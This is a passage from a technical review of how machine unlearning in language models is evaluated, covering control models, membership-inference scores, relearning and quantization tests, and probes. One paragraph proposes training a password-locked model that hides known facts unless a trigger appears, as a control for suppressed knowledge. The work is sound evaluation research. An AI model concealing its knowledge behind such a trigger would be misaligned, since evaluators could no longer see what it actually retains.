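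The KS-Test measures any difference from the retain-only model, whether above or below it. A model that has firmly learned false answers should prefer them to the true ones, which moves its Truth Ratios away from those of a model with no preference. The KS-Test should then give it a large distance, as if it held the facts. Yet with equal variants, an overall AUC of 0.991 requires an AUC of at least 0.97 against the false-answer models, so those models must have stayed closer to the reference than almost all the positive ones did. They may have learned their false answers too lightly to serve as the hard controls they were meant to be.

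The result also conflicts with the comparison of unlearning methods, where the KS-Test gave a distance of 0.140 for the model trained on all the data and 0.150 for the retain-only model. A metric that separates the pools almost perfectly would usually rank those two correctly. More heavily trained models in the positive pool might explain the difference, but checking this would require the individual scores. A cleaner test would use a reference model with its own training seed, keep it out of both pools and report the AUC for each kind of negative control.

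### Unlearned models as a third population

The main objection to the pool test is that evaluators apply metrics to unlearned models, but neither pool contains any. An unlearned model learned the facts and then went through training designed to lower its scores. That training may have erased the facts, suppressed them or damaged the whole model. A metric can therefore separate the two pools perfectly and still be useless on unlearned models.

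If all 30 positive controls, drawn from three variants, score above 0.7 and every negative control scores below 0.3, the AUC is 1. Now suppose ten suppressed models still hold the facts but score below 0.1, lower than all the negative controls. The metric would misclassify all ten as unlearned. Adding them to the positive pool as a fourth variant would lower the AUC to 30/40, or 0.75.

An example from Lee and colleagues suggests that this happens in practice. They examined a model that IdkDPO had trained to prefer "I don't know" to the correct answers, and tested whether it still retained the fact that an author wrote historical fiction. Their Logit Lens metric, which reads a model's intermediate states through the target model's output layer, had an AUC of 0.927 on the pools but rated this fact as 80% erased. The Unlearning Depth Score, which first passes those states through the target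 model's later layers, rated it as 21% erased. The unlearning had apparently changed how the model represented the fact without removing it. Ordinary training had not produced such a change in the controls, so the Logit Lens's AUC on the pools gave little indication of this error.

Metrics that do well on the pools can also give conflicting results for the same unlearning method. For a model unlearned with UNDIAL, the Unlearning Depth Score was 0.871, which is close to full erasure, but a combined membership score was only 0.091 on a scale where 1 means a match with the retain-only model. Both scores could be accurate, because UNDIAL deliberately lowers the model's confidence in the forgotten answers. If it lowers it too far, membership tests will detect a large difference from the retain-only model even though the facts are gone. None of the controls was over-unlearned, so results on the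 pools can't tell us how to interpret the conflict.

A metric can fail more simply when unlearning damages the model. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, a model unlearned by gradient ascent scored 0% on the forget set's Cloze and classification questions and 0.003 on ROUGE-L. Its combined forgetting score was the second highest of ten methods, but it scored close to zero on retained questions and often produced repetitive text. A low BLEU or ROUGE score could not distinguish this model from one that had lost only the target facts.

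The mismatch can make a metric look worse as well as better. Unlearned models in these studies start from a target model trained on the original question-answer pairs. A metric that depends on the wording of those pairs gets a lower faithfulness score when the positive models include ones trained on biographies, but an evaluator who tests only models derived from the original pairs may never encounter this problem. A low pooled AUC is therefore a reason to examine the individual blocks before discarding a metric.

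Controls that have been through unlearning would make the test more realistic. Applying an unlearning method to a retain-only model, which never learned the target facts, would produce a negative control with the method's side effects. For a suppressed positive control, a researcher could train a model on the facts and then train it to refuse unless the question contains a password. If the model answered correctly with the password, the researcher would know that it still had the facts, and could then score it on questions without the password. None of the three studies includes either kind of control.

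In its defence, the original study also stress-tests each metric on models that the metric judged to be successfully unlearned, by compressing their weights or briefly retraining them on the forget set. If a model relearns the facts much faster than a retain-only model learns them, the metric probably missed them the first time. These tests reveal failures that the pools cannot. The Truth Ratio scored only 0.43 out of 1 on the relearning test, despite having the highest faithfulness.

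The stress tests cover only part of the gap. They leave out badly damaged models, although a separate utility test should reject most of those. They also measure a score's stability but not its accuracy. In the image-and-text study, Cloze had a combined robustness score of 0.986 although it barely separated the pools. A metric that misses suppressed facts both before and after the weights are compressed will look as stable as one that correctly finds nothing.

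## Held-out data and scores measured against the retain-only model

In addition to control models, a privacy test usually uses a control dataset, called a holdout set, that resembles the forget set but played no part in training. The evaluator checks whether the unlearned model treats the two sets alike. If it doesn't, an outsider may be able to work out which data the developer removed.

*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark for unlearning news articles and the Harry Potter books from language models with 7 billion parameters. It gives the example of a patient whose record a developer removes from a diagnostic model. An attacker who can tell that the record was once in the training data can link the patient to the disease, even if the model no longer reproduces any of the record.

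### Membership inference as an unlearning test

A model usually predicts text from its training data more accurately than other text, so a simple attack compares the model's loss, or prediction error, on every forget and holdout example. The evaluator summarises the comparison as an AUC, here the probability that a random forget example has a higher loss than a random holdout example. If the two sets are alike and the model trained on neither, the AUC should be about 0.5.

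For a target model that has memorised the forget set, the AUC is near 0. Unlearning raises the loss on the forget set. The AUC stays below 0.5 if unlearning stops too early and rises above 0.5 if it goes too far. An AUC of 0.9 is as revealing as one of 0.1, because an attacker can look for text with suspiciously high loss as easily as text with suspiciously low loss.

Small samples make the AUC noisy. With 40 forget examples, as in TOFU's smallest forget set, and 40 holdout examples, an AUC whose true value is 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.065. With 400 of each, the standard error is about 0.02. An AUC of 0.40 could therefore easily be chance with 40 examples of each, but not with 400.

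An AUC of 0.5 also doesn't prove that the model matches a retain-only model. Unlearning that damages the model overall can raise the loss on forget and holdout examples equally, which leaves the AUC at 0.5.

### Holdout sets that differ from the forget set

Suppose the forget set contains news articles from August and the holdout set contains articles from October. If 40% of the October articles mention an event from after August, a simple rule can label those as holdout articles. The rule ranks 40% of the forget-holdout pairs correctly and ties on the rest, so its AUC is 0.4 + 0.6 × ½ = 0.70.

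This attack is blind: it never queries the model, so its score contains no information about what the model learned. If a real membership attack also reached 0.70 on these articles, it might be detecting only their dates. It could reach the same score against the retain-only model, because articles about new events may be harder for that model to predict.

Differences in topic and style cause the same problem. In MUSE's book corpus, the forget set contains the Harry Potter novels and the retain set contains pages from a fan wiki. A reader could tell a page of dialogue from a wiki page without a model. The retain set would also be unsuitable as held-out data because the model trained on it.

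Random assignment is the best protection against differences between the forget and holdout sets. Lee, Huang and colleagues built their news corpus from BBC articles published after August 2023, which they divided randomly into forget, retain and holdout sets. Dorna and colleagues used TOFU's original prompts to generate invented authors for its holdout set. These authors closely match the original ones, but the split isn't random because they come from a separate batch. Chen and colleagues recommend matching holdout examples to forget examples by task, answer length, how often each answer occurs and whether they include images.

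A blind attack is also a useful check on these designs and takes little compute. An evaluator can train a simple text classifier to separate forget examples from holdout examples, then measure its AUC on examples it wasn't trained on. An AUC well above 0.5 means the sets differ, so 0.5 is the wrong expected score for the membership test. An AUC near 0.5 is weaker evidence that the sets match, because a language model might pick up differences that a simple classifier misses.

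Random assignment is often impossible for real deletion requests. If a developer trained on everything a person wrote, none of that person's text is left to hold out. Text by someone else differs in style and subject, so an evaluator who uses it has to correct for those differences.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Evaluation Through Subset Statistical Independence*, propose a test that uses no retain-only model or membership attack, so it relies even more on the holdout set. They reason that training on a group of images makes the model's outputs for those images statistically dependent on one another. They split the forget set into two random halves, measure the dependence between the two halves' outputs, and do the same for a group of retained images and a group of test images. The forget set passes if its result is closer to that of the test images than to that of the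 retained images.

The test was checked on retrained image classifiers, where the correct answers are known. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 5% of the data removed, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.87 for groups of 400 images and 0.99 for groups of 2,000. A smaller network with 20% of the data removed scored 0.45 on groups of 400, no better than guessing. The pass rule is also lenient towards over-unlearning, because a forget set far from both reference groups still passes if it is slightly closer to the test images.

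### PrivLeak: rescaling by the retain-only model

If forget and holdout examples differ, a retain-only model shows what AUC to expect without training on the forget set. Lee, Huang and colleagues use it in a score called PrivLeak:

PrivLeak = (AUC of unlearned model − AUC of retain-only model) / AUC of retain-only model.

They calculate the AUC with an attack called Min-K, which averages the log-probabilities of only the least likely tokens in a text.

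If the retain-only model's AUC is 0.40 and the unlearned model's is 0.52, PrivLeak is (0.52 − 0.40)/0.40 = 0.30, or 30%. The retain-only AUC is below 0.5 because the forget text is naturally easier to predict than the holdout text. Unlearning has removed that advantage, so the model is over-unlearned. An evaluator who expected an AUC of 0.5 would call the unlearned model almost perfect and might conclude that the retain-only model had memorised the forget set.

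This reading follows Lee, Huang and colleagues, who use positive values for over-unlearning and negative values for under-unlearning. But they also describe the forget examples as the attack's positive class. A higher AUC would then normally indicate more memorisation, which would reverse the signs. Anyone who reimplements the score needs to check its direction on the target model, where it should be strongly negative.

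The direction also affects the size of the score. If the AUC is instead the probability that a forget example has the lower loss, the two values in the example become 0.60 and 0.48, and PrivLeak becomes −20%. The AUCs still differ by 0.12, but the formula divides that difference by 0.60 instead of 0.40. The range is also uneven: with a retain-only AUC of 0.40, PrivLeak can fall to −100% but rise to 150%, so positive and negative scores of equal size do not represent equally complete failures.

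Lee, Huang and colleagues tested eight unlearning methods and found that most reduced memorisation but only one avoided severe privacy leakage. *GROM* (2026) introduces a method that edits weights directly, without gradient-based training, and reports a PrivLeak of −3.80% for it on MUSE's news corpus. NPO and GradDiff, two common methods that lower the probability of forget-set text, scored above 100%, which means the models they produced were heavily over-unlearned. A score above 100% requires the unlearned model's AUC to be more than twice the retain-only model's. If the retain-only model's AUC is 0.48, the unlearned model's must be above 0.96, so nearly every forget article has a higher loss than nearly every holdout article.

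A PrivLeak of zero can hide the same problem. If half the forget examples have a lower loss than every holdout example and the other half have a higher loss than every holdout example, the AUC is exactly 0.5. An attacker who looked for both unusually low and unusually high losses could still identify every forget example.

### Swapping the forget and holdout sets

PrivLeak needs a retain-only model to correct for differences between the forget set and the held-out set. *A Reliable Cryptographic Framework for Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation* (2024) describes a different correction, the SWAP test, which swaps the roles of the two sets.

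The retain set is R, and the other two sets, F and T, must be the same size. In the first run, the evaluator trains a model on R and F, unlearns F and uses T as the holdout set. The second run swaps the roles of F and T. The attack's advantage in each run is the share of forgotten examples it labels as forgotten, minus the share of holdout examples it labels as forgotten. The final score is the absolute value of the average advantage over the two runs.

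In both runs, retraining produces a model trained only on R, so the attack labels the same expected share *a* of F and the same expected share *b* of T as forgotten each time. Its advantage is *a* − *b* in the first run and *b* − *a* in the second, which average to zero. In this invented example, F and T differ enough that the attack labels 70% of F and 40% of T as forgotten even after retraining. An imperfect unlearning method raises the share labeled as forgotten by 10 percentage points for whichever set it is applied to.

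| Method | F forgotten, T held out | T forgotten, F held out | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 0.70 − 0.40 = 0.30 | 0.40 − 0.70 = −0.30 | 0 |
| Imperfect unlearning | 0.80 − 0.40 = 0.40 | 0.50 − 0.70 = −0.20 | 0.10 |

The average recovers the 10 points that remained after unlearning and removes the original difference between F and T. It does this for every possible attack, whereas PrivLeak requires a new baseline measurement for each one.

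The swap must be exact. The same paper proves that if two random splits overlap, some attack can reach an advantage of 1 against any unlearning method, including retraining. One such attack, also blind, labels as forgotten the examples that both splits put in the forget set.

The zero is an expected value, so individual runs still vary with the training seed. The test also requires a second original model, trained on T in place of F, which takes about as much compute as retraining. It therefore suits benchmark builders better than a developer who wants to check a single large model after a deletion request.

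### Forget Quality

TOFU's own privacy score, Forget Quality, uses the retain-only model but no holdout set. The evaluator calculates the Truth Ratio of every forget-set question for the unlearned model and for the retain-only model, then compares the two distributions with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. The test statistic, D, is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions at any value. For example, if 45% of the unlearned model's Truth Ratios are at or below 0.6, compared with 30% of the retain-only model's, the gap at 0.6 is 0.15.

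Forget Quality is the p-value of the test, the probability of a gap at least as large as D if both sets of Truth Ratios came from the same distribution. A high value is good, but it depends on the number of questions as well as on how well the models match. When D is 0.15, the p-value is about 0.76 on TOFU's smallest forget set, which has 40 questions, and about 0.0002 on its largest, which has 400. The same mismatch therefore looks like a success on one and a clear failure on the other. A high Forget Quality on the smallest set may mean only that the test had too little data to detect a difference.

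The test penalises over-unlearning as well as under-unlearning, but it can miss one kind of difference between the models. TOFU's original Truth Ratio does not show which answer a model ranks as more likely, so the distributions can match even if the two models rank the answers in opposite order.

Chen and colleagues report D itself for image-and-text models, so lower values are better. The retain-only model scored 0.150, worse than the target model's 0.140. They say they measure D "against the matched Retain-Only reference". If that reference were the same model scored on the same questions, the retain-only model's D would be zero, not 0.150.

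The paper does not explain the value. The reference may have been a second retain-only model trained with another seed, or the code may have compared Truth Ratios from different sets of questions. Mistakenly using the target model as the reference would not explain it, because the target model's D would then be zero. The JS distance, a second measure of distance from the reference, shows the same reversal, at 0.337 for the retain-only model and 0.281 for the target model.

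Sampling error makes the reversal less surprising. All the published values of D are multiples of 0.01, which suggests that each distribution covers about 100 questions. Two samples of that size from the same distribution would give a D above 0.19 about 5% of the time. Of the ten unlearning methods, only gradient ascent exceeds this threshold, at 0.330. The other nine range from 0.06 to 0.14, so their ranking on this metric could be mostly noise. Even the target model is statistically indistinguishable from the reference, which fits the earlier evidence that it learned little from the forget set.

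### Attacks fitted to each example

Some text is easier to predict than other text, and this variation can hide the effect of unlearning from an attack that uses one loss threshold for every example. Consider 100 examples whose losses, in models that never trained on them, are 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1.00. If unlearning leaves each loss 0.005 lower, a random unlearned example has a lower loss than a random unseen one only 50.5% of the time, but an attacker who knew each example's normal loss would classify every one correctly.

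Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*, call the first kind of attack a population attack and the second a per-example attack. They define the task as a game in which a challenger trains a model, unlearns the forget set and flips a coin to decide whether to show the attacker a forgotten example or an unseen one. The attacker, who knows the training and unlearning algorithms, guesses which it is.

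To attack one example, the attacker trains many models that include the example and then unlearn it, and many others that never include it. These models give two distributions of scores. The attacker then compares how likely the observed score is under each:

likelihood ratio = p(score | example unlearned) / p(score | example never in training).

For instance, the example's loss might average 1.5 in models that unlearned it and 2.0 in models that never trained on it. If both distributions are normal with a standard deviation of 0.2, an observed loss of 1.6 is about 6.5 times as likely if the model unlearned the example. The models that never trained on the example serve as retain-only models for that one example.

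In experiments with an image classifier and with PaLM 2, a Google language model, Hayes and colleagues found that population attacks substantially overestimate the privacy that unlearning provides. The methods removed some examples faster than others, so any single stopping time protected some examples better than others. A simple attempt to choose a separate stopping time for each example did not solve this. Two leading methods also made more than half of the examples kept in the training set easier to identify.

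Naderloui, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning*, add that random forget sets contain mostly safe examples and so make unlearning look better than it is. They aimed their attacks at examples that models memorise unusually strongly. When allowed to wrongly flag 1% of unseen examples, the attacks identified at least 20% of the images unlearned by a method based on gradient ascent and up to 54% of short token sequences from Wikipedia text, compared with 1% for guessing.

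An average score can understate such a result. If 20% of forgotten examples stand out completely and the rest look like unseen data, the AUC is only 0.1 away from 0.5. The targeted results describe the most exposed people in a dataset, so they are weak evidence about a typical deletion request.

Naderloui and colleagues also separate two questions that call for different controls. To measure privacy, they use unseen data as the control and ask whether an attacker with only the unlearned model can tell a removed example from one that was never in the training data. To measure how well unlearning worked, they use retrained models as the control and ask whether the output for a removed example came from the unlearned model or a retrained one. A model that is damaged overall can pass the first test but fail the second.

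Attackers who also have the original model are harder to defend against. In *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning*, Fu, Naderloui and colleagues (2026) compared a model's outputs before and after unlearning to classify images as forgotten, retained or unseen. The attack's overall F1 score reached 95.6% for a ResNet-18 classifier unlearned with SISA, which splits the training data among several models and retrains only those affected by a deletion. SISA is an exact method, so the removed images had no remaining influence on the new models, but the attack still succeeded because removing them changed the outputs.

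A successful attack is therefore not always evidence of incomplete unlearning. To check, an evaluator can run the same attack on a retrained model and see how much better it does on the unlearned one. Fu and colleagues also found that an existing attack labelled 80% of retained CIFAR-10 images as training data before retraining and 91% after. Those percentages cover retained images only, so some of the increase could come from the attack labelling more images of every kind as training data.

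### How the reference changes the ranking of methods

Dorna and colleagues ranked eight unlearning methods on TOFU in two ways. Both rankings take the harmonic mean of a forgetting score and a utility score, which measures general usefulness, and one also includes a privacy score in the mean. The privacy score measures how closely the results of four membership attacks on the unlearned model match those on the retain-only model. The table gives each method's rank in brackets.

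| Method | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | Combined with privacy | Combined without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 (1) | 0.49 (6) |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 (2) | 0.53 (5) |
| UNDIAL | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.42 (3) | 0.40 (7) |
| AltPO | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.15 (tied 4) | 0.76 (2) |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 (tied 4) | 0.69 (4) |
| IdkNLL | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.93 | 0.15 (tied 4) | 0.14 (8) |
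| IdkDPO | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.14 (7) | 0.71 (3) |
| GradDiff | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 (8) | 0.87 (1) |

GradDiff ranks last when the privacy score is included and first when it is left out, while SimNPO falls from first to sixth. Over-unlearning explains the change. GradDiff raises the model's error on the forget set while continuing to train on the retain set, and its forgetting score of 0.97 is far above the retain-only model's 0.31. This excess makes the forgotten answers abnormally unlikely, which membership attacks detect easily.

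This result holds without the membership attacks. If methods are ranked by how close their forgetting score is to the retain-only model's 0.31, SimNPO comes first, with a difference of 0.01, and GradDiff comes last, with a difference of 0.66. Rewarding the lowest possible knowledge score instead reverses their order.

The retain-only model scores poorly when privacy is left out. Dorna and colleagues list its combined score as 0.58 in both rankings, but the harmonic mean of its forgetting and utility scores is about 0.47. Six of the eight methods score higher than that, even though they are supposed to match the retain-only model. Chen and colleagues' results for image-and-text models have a similar problem, with eight of ten methods getting a higher combined forgetting score than the retain-only model.

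GradDiff's fall to last place also depends on the harmonic mean, which its privacy score of 0.003 pulls almost to zero. With an ordinary average of the three scores, SimNPO would still be first, at 0.65, but GradDiff would be second, at 0.59. A harmonic mean suits a developer who considers a privacy failure unacceptable however well the model scores on the other measures.

Tuning also affects the ranking. Dorna and colleagues chose each method's settings by forgetting and utility alone, because a developer who needs unlearning would not normally have a retain-only model to tune against. This favours settings that forget as much as possible, including ones that over-unlearn. GradDiff might have had a better privacy score with milder settings, so the results show each method's privacy when tuned this way, not the best it could achieve.

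Over-unlearning is no use to a patient who wants to hide that a record was ever in the training data, but GradDiff's low privacy score may not matter to someone who only wants to remove hazardous knowledge from a model.

### How the choice of attack changes the ranking

Chen and colleagues ran five membership attacks on each model. LOSS uses the average loss, ZLib divides that loss by the compressed length of the answer, and GradNorm uses the size of the gradient, which measures how strongly further training on an example would change the model's weights. Min-K++ adjusts Min-K for how predictable each token is in its context. Their score is 1 if the attack's AUC is 0.5 and 0 if the attack separates the two sets perfectly in either direction. MANU removes selected neurons, and MIP-Editor edits connected paths of neurons.

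| Model | LOSS | ZLib | GradNorm | Min-K | Min-K++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target model | 0.840 | 0.748 | 0.536 | 0.969 | 0.965 |
| Retain-only model | 0.954 | 0.856 | 0.456 | 0.884 | 0.846 |
| GradDiff | 0.872 | 0.969 | 0.000 | 0.665 | 0.590 |
| NPO | 0.907 | 0.798 | 0.000 | 0.961 | 0.902 |
| MANU | 0.806 | 0.720 | 0.423 | 0.940 | 0.997 |
| MIP-Editor | 0.853 | 0.759 | 0.494 | 0.972 | 0.995 |

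Of the ten methods tested, GradDiff ranks first on ZLib, ninth on Min-K and joint last on GradNorm. NPO ranks first on LOSS and joint last on GradNorm. MANU ranks first on Min-K++ but eighth on both LOSS and ZLib. An evaluator who ran only one attack could therefore rank any of these three methods first or near the bottom, depending on the attack.

The retain-only row also shows why an AUC of 0.5 is a poor target here. The retain-only model never trained on the forget set, yet its GradNorm score of 0.456 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.23 or 0.77. On three of the five attacks, the target model, which did train on the forget set, scores higher than the retain-only model and so looks more private. Chen and colleagues write that successful deletion means approaching the retain-only model's result, but their score rises as the AUC approaches 0.5.

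*A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compares attacks on image classifiers in two settings. In the first, an auditor knows which examples were in the training data and can tune the attack on them. In the second, an outside attacker has to tune it on other data. The paper finds that how well an attack does compared with others depends heavily on the setting and the metric. An attack that is best at identifying a few training examples with very few false alarms may not be best at finding nearly all of them. The first ability matters more for a patient's medical record, and the second for a copyright owner who wants to find every copied work.

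## Controls in relearning, quantization and internal tests

Evaluators cannot tell from output scores whether facts are missing or suppressed, so they also run relearning, quantization and internal tests. A relearning test trains the unlearned model further to see whether the removed information returns unusually fast. A quantization test stores the weights at lower precision and tests the model again, because lower precision can undo the small weight changes some unlearning methods make. Internal tests examine the numbers a model computes between its input and its output. Each test needs a control because it can give a positive result on a model that never had the facts.

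### Tests that add information themselves

Training on the forget set teaches the facts to any model, including a retain-only model, so an unlearned model's perfect score after such training doesn't show what it knew before. If a retain-only model improves much more slowly with the same training, the unlearned model probably still had some of the knowledge.

A relearning test can mislead even when its training data does not contain the answers, as Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) show in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*. They wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's fictitious authors, ten for each, and trained Phi-1.5 on 100, 200 or 500 of them. Microsoft released Phi-1.5 before TOFU existed, so the model knew nothing about these authors. Its accuracy still rose significantly on the held-out questions, which were about other authors. Feng and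 colleagues attribute the gain to spurious correlations in the benchmark, and practice with the question format may also have helped. Without a control, an evaluator who saw the same gain in an unlearned model would have counted all of it as recovered knowledge.

Feng and colleagues cite work by Łucki and colleagues on a model that had unlearned hazardous biology. Its accuracy fell from 64.4% to 29.9% with unlearning, then rose to 62.4% after training on a handful of examples from outside the forget set. New learning alone probably can't explain such a large gain from so little data, but a control would show how much it contributed.

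Prompts can add information too. Some tests search for a string of text that, when placed before a question, makes the model answer correctly. Feng and colleagues estimate that a string of 100 tokens can hold about 1,500 bits, while the correct answers in one such test amounted to about 1,430 bits. The string could therefore carry the answers, but the estimate doesn't show that it did, and the search had used fewer than ten of the roughly 1,300 questions.

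Their experiment is better evidence. They trained a small Llama model on the test answers, used it to find such a string, and gave the string to the original model, which had not been trained on the answers. Its accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. However, the string may have made the model better at multiple-choice questions in general. A string found with a model that had not been trained on the answers would have been a useful control. In a related test on an unlearned model, accuracy with the string was 53.9% when the model chose a letter but only 26.3% when it had to write out the answer, which suggests that much of the gain was specific to the format.

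Format also affects relearning. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that training on text about other people can restore forgotten answers if the text has the same format as the forgotten data, but text about the same people in a different format does not. Feng and colleagues similarly found that models tended to relearn from fewer examples when the formats matched. A failed recovery may therefore mean only that the evaluator chose the wrong format. A retain-only control also needs training data in the same format as the unlearned model's.

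### The relearning and quantization ratios

Dorna and colleagues run both tests on models that a metric has classified as unlearned. In the relearning test, they train each unlearned model on all of forget10 for one epoch and do the same with a retain-only model. The metric's relearning score is

R = min(r, 1), where r = (gain of the retain-only model) / (gain of the unlearned model),

and each gain is the metric's value after training minus its value before. Suppose ROUGE rises from 0.40 to 0.50 for the retain-only model and from 0.35 to 0.60 for an unlearned one. The gains are 0.10 and 0.25, so R is 0.40. The unlearned model recovered two and a half times as fast, which suggests that ROUGE missed something when it classified the model as unlearned.

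The ratio depends on where each model starts. An over-unlearned model might begin at 0.05 and also end at 0.50. Its gain would be 0.45 and R only 0.22, even though it scores no higher than the retain-only model after the same training. Part of its gain may be a return to the answer style that unlearning suppressed. To address this problem when comparing unlearning methods, *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) chooses checkpoints with nearly identical scores before relearning and compares their scores afterwards. Evaluators could compare an unlearned model with a retain-only model in the same way.

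The quantization test rounds the weights to 4-bit precision. Its score is

Q = min(q, 1), where q = (score before rounding) / (score after rounding).

If a model's score rises from 0.20 to 0.25, Q is 0.80. The formula printed in the paper appears to have the two scores reversed, which would reward a rise. Lee and colleagues restate it in the form used here, which fits its purpose.

This ratio doesn't include a retain-only model, on the reasoning that rounding adds no information about the forget set, so a higher score must come from something the model already contained. But rounding also changes the weights, which can raise a score slightly by chance. Rounding a retain-only model too would show how large such changes normally are. They matter most for scores near zero, because a rise from 0.01 to 0.02 gives the same Q as a rise from 0.30 to 0.60. This may be one reason Probability scored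 only 0.60 on this test while ROUGE scored 0.93.

Chen and colleagues avoid the problem near zero by applying the ratio to an unlearning score, which is high when the model shows little knowledge. However, this makes the ratio less sensitive to small increases in knowledge. If a model's knowledge score doubles from 0.05 to 0.10, its unlearning score falls from 0.95 to 0.90. Their Q is then 0.95, where the earlier formula gives 0.50. This difference helps explain why the LOSS attack scored 0.988 for quantization in their study and 0.48 in the one by Dorna and colleagues, and it means the two figures are not comparable.

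### Why broken models have to be left out

Dorna and colleagues' 20% limit on utility loss matters in these tests because a broken model cannot recover much and so looks robust. In the image-and-text comparison, the model unlearned by gradient ascent scored 0.999 after quantization and 0.997 after relearning, where 1 means it showed none of the forgotten information. Its utility score was 0.066, compared with 0.421 for the target model.

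*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) found the same pattern in 11 versions of Llama-3.1-8B that had undergone unlearning of hazardous knowledge. The RMU and Adaptive-RMU versions, which had changed mainly in how they handled the target subject, regained 27 and 30 percentage points of accuracy after relearning. Models whose behaviour had also changed on general text regained little because they had already collapsed.

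A relearning test should also give a clear result on a model that is known to hold the facts. Chen and colleagues applied relearning to their target and retain-only models and got almost identical forgetting scores, 0.759 and 0.760. At that amount of training, the test could not distinguish a model already trained on the forget set from one that was not. The target model had originally learned little from the forget set, so the problem may lie more with the benchmark than with the test.

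### Penalising falls as well as rises

The original ratios give full marks to any model whose score falls after quantization or that relearns more slowly than the retain-only model. Lee and colleagues object that a fall can be an error too. Rounding can damage a model's ability to write fluent answers, for example, which lowers ROUGE whatever the model knows. Their symmetric versions are

Q = 1 − |after − before| / (after + before)

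R = 1 − |gain of unlearned − gain of retain-only| / (|gain of unlearned| + |gain of retain-only|).

| Invented case | Original score | Symmetric score |
|---|---|---|
| Relearning: unlearned gains 0.25, retain-only gains 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Relearning: unlearned gains 0.05, retain-only gains 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Quantization: score rises from 0.20 to 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Quantization: score falls from 0.20 to 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

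The symmetric versions penalise changes in the direction that the original left unpenalised, but they penalise recovery less. When the original relearning ratio r is between 0 and 1, the symmetric score is 2r/(1 + r), which is higher than r. The same holds for quantization.

In both studies, the models relearned for one epoch on the same data at the same learning rate, but Dorna and colleagues had a pool of about 400 unlearned models, while Lee and colleagues had 150.

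| Metric | Relearning, original | Relearning, symmetric | Quantization, original | Quantization, symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction Strength | 0.68 | 0.770 | 0.95 | 0.970 |
| Probability | 0.70 | 0.642 | 0.60 | 0.924 |
| LOSS | 0.57 | 0.519 | 0.48 | 0.935 |
| ROUGE | 0.48 | 0.203 | 0.93 | 0.934 |
| Paraphrased ROUGE | 0.45 | 0.064 | 0.93 | 0.951 |
| Truth Ratio | 0.43 | 0.234 | 0.92 | 0.996 |

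ROUGE's relearning score fell from 0.48 to 0.203 and the Truth Ratio's from 0.43 to 0.234. The new formula could have caused this only if many models relearned more slowly than the retain-only model. For ROUGE, however, Lee and colleagues report that unlearned models recovered far faster than the retain-only model. The new formula raises the score for such models, so ROUGE's fall must have another cause, such as the different pool of models. If every model had the same ratio, a symmetric score of 0.203 would mean that unlearned models gained almost nine times as much as the retain-only model.

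The retain-only model could also contribute to the difference between the studies. Its gain enters the calculation for every unlearned model, and Lee and colleagues plot only one retain-only model. If its ROUGE happened to rise by 0.02 instead of 0.05, the original ratio would fall by 60% for every unlearned model that recovered faster. Repeating the relearning on several retain-only models would show how much of the difference between the studies is due to chance.

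The change of formula explains only part of the rise in the LOSS quantization score from 0.48 to 0.935. If the same models had produced both scores, it could have raised 0.48 to at most 0.65. Dorna and colleagues restricted this test to models unlearned at the lowest learning rate, where quantization undoes unlearning most effectively. Lee and colleagues describe no such restriction, so their test was probably easier to pass.

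These changes affect which metric an evaluator would choose. Among the 12 metrics that both studies share, Extraction Strength has the best combined score for faithfulness and robustness in each study, but the Truth Ratio falls from third to ninth. Its faithfulness barely changed, so the drop comes from its low relearning score.

### Probes and random labels

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property from a model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for each token. Like the image classifiers, a probe can also learn the property from its own labelled examples. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself.

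Hewitt and Liang trained probes to read parts of speech from ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same in every sentence. "Ran" might always have the tag for an adjective, for example. These tags were unrelated to the language ELMo had learned from, so a probe could predict them well only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They define selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

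| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All three probes predicted the real tags about equally well, but the large one could also memorise almost any set of tags, so its 97.3% accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. The control can also change how layers compare. With a linear probe, ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second, 97.2% against 96.6%, but the second had higher selectivity, 31.4 against 26.0. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may do better only because it makes individual words easier to recognise.

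*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still presents selectivity as a baseline for probes, but it has critics. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that a simple lookup table could solve the control task for every word in the probe's training data, so the task may be too unlike real language to be a good comparison. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on a control task dropped substantially when the model had random weights. Control accuracy therefore depends on the model's hidden states as well as on the probe, so subtracting it may remove more than the probe's own contribution.

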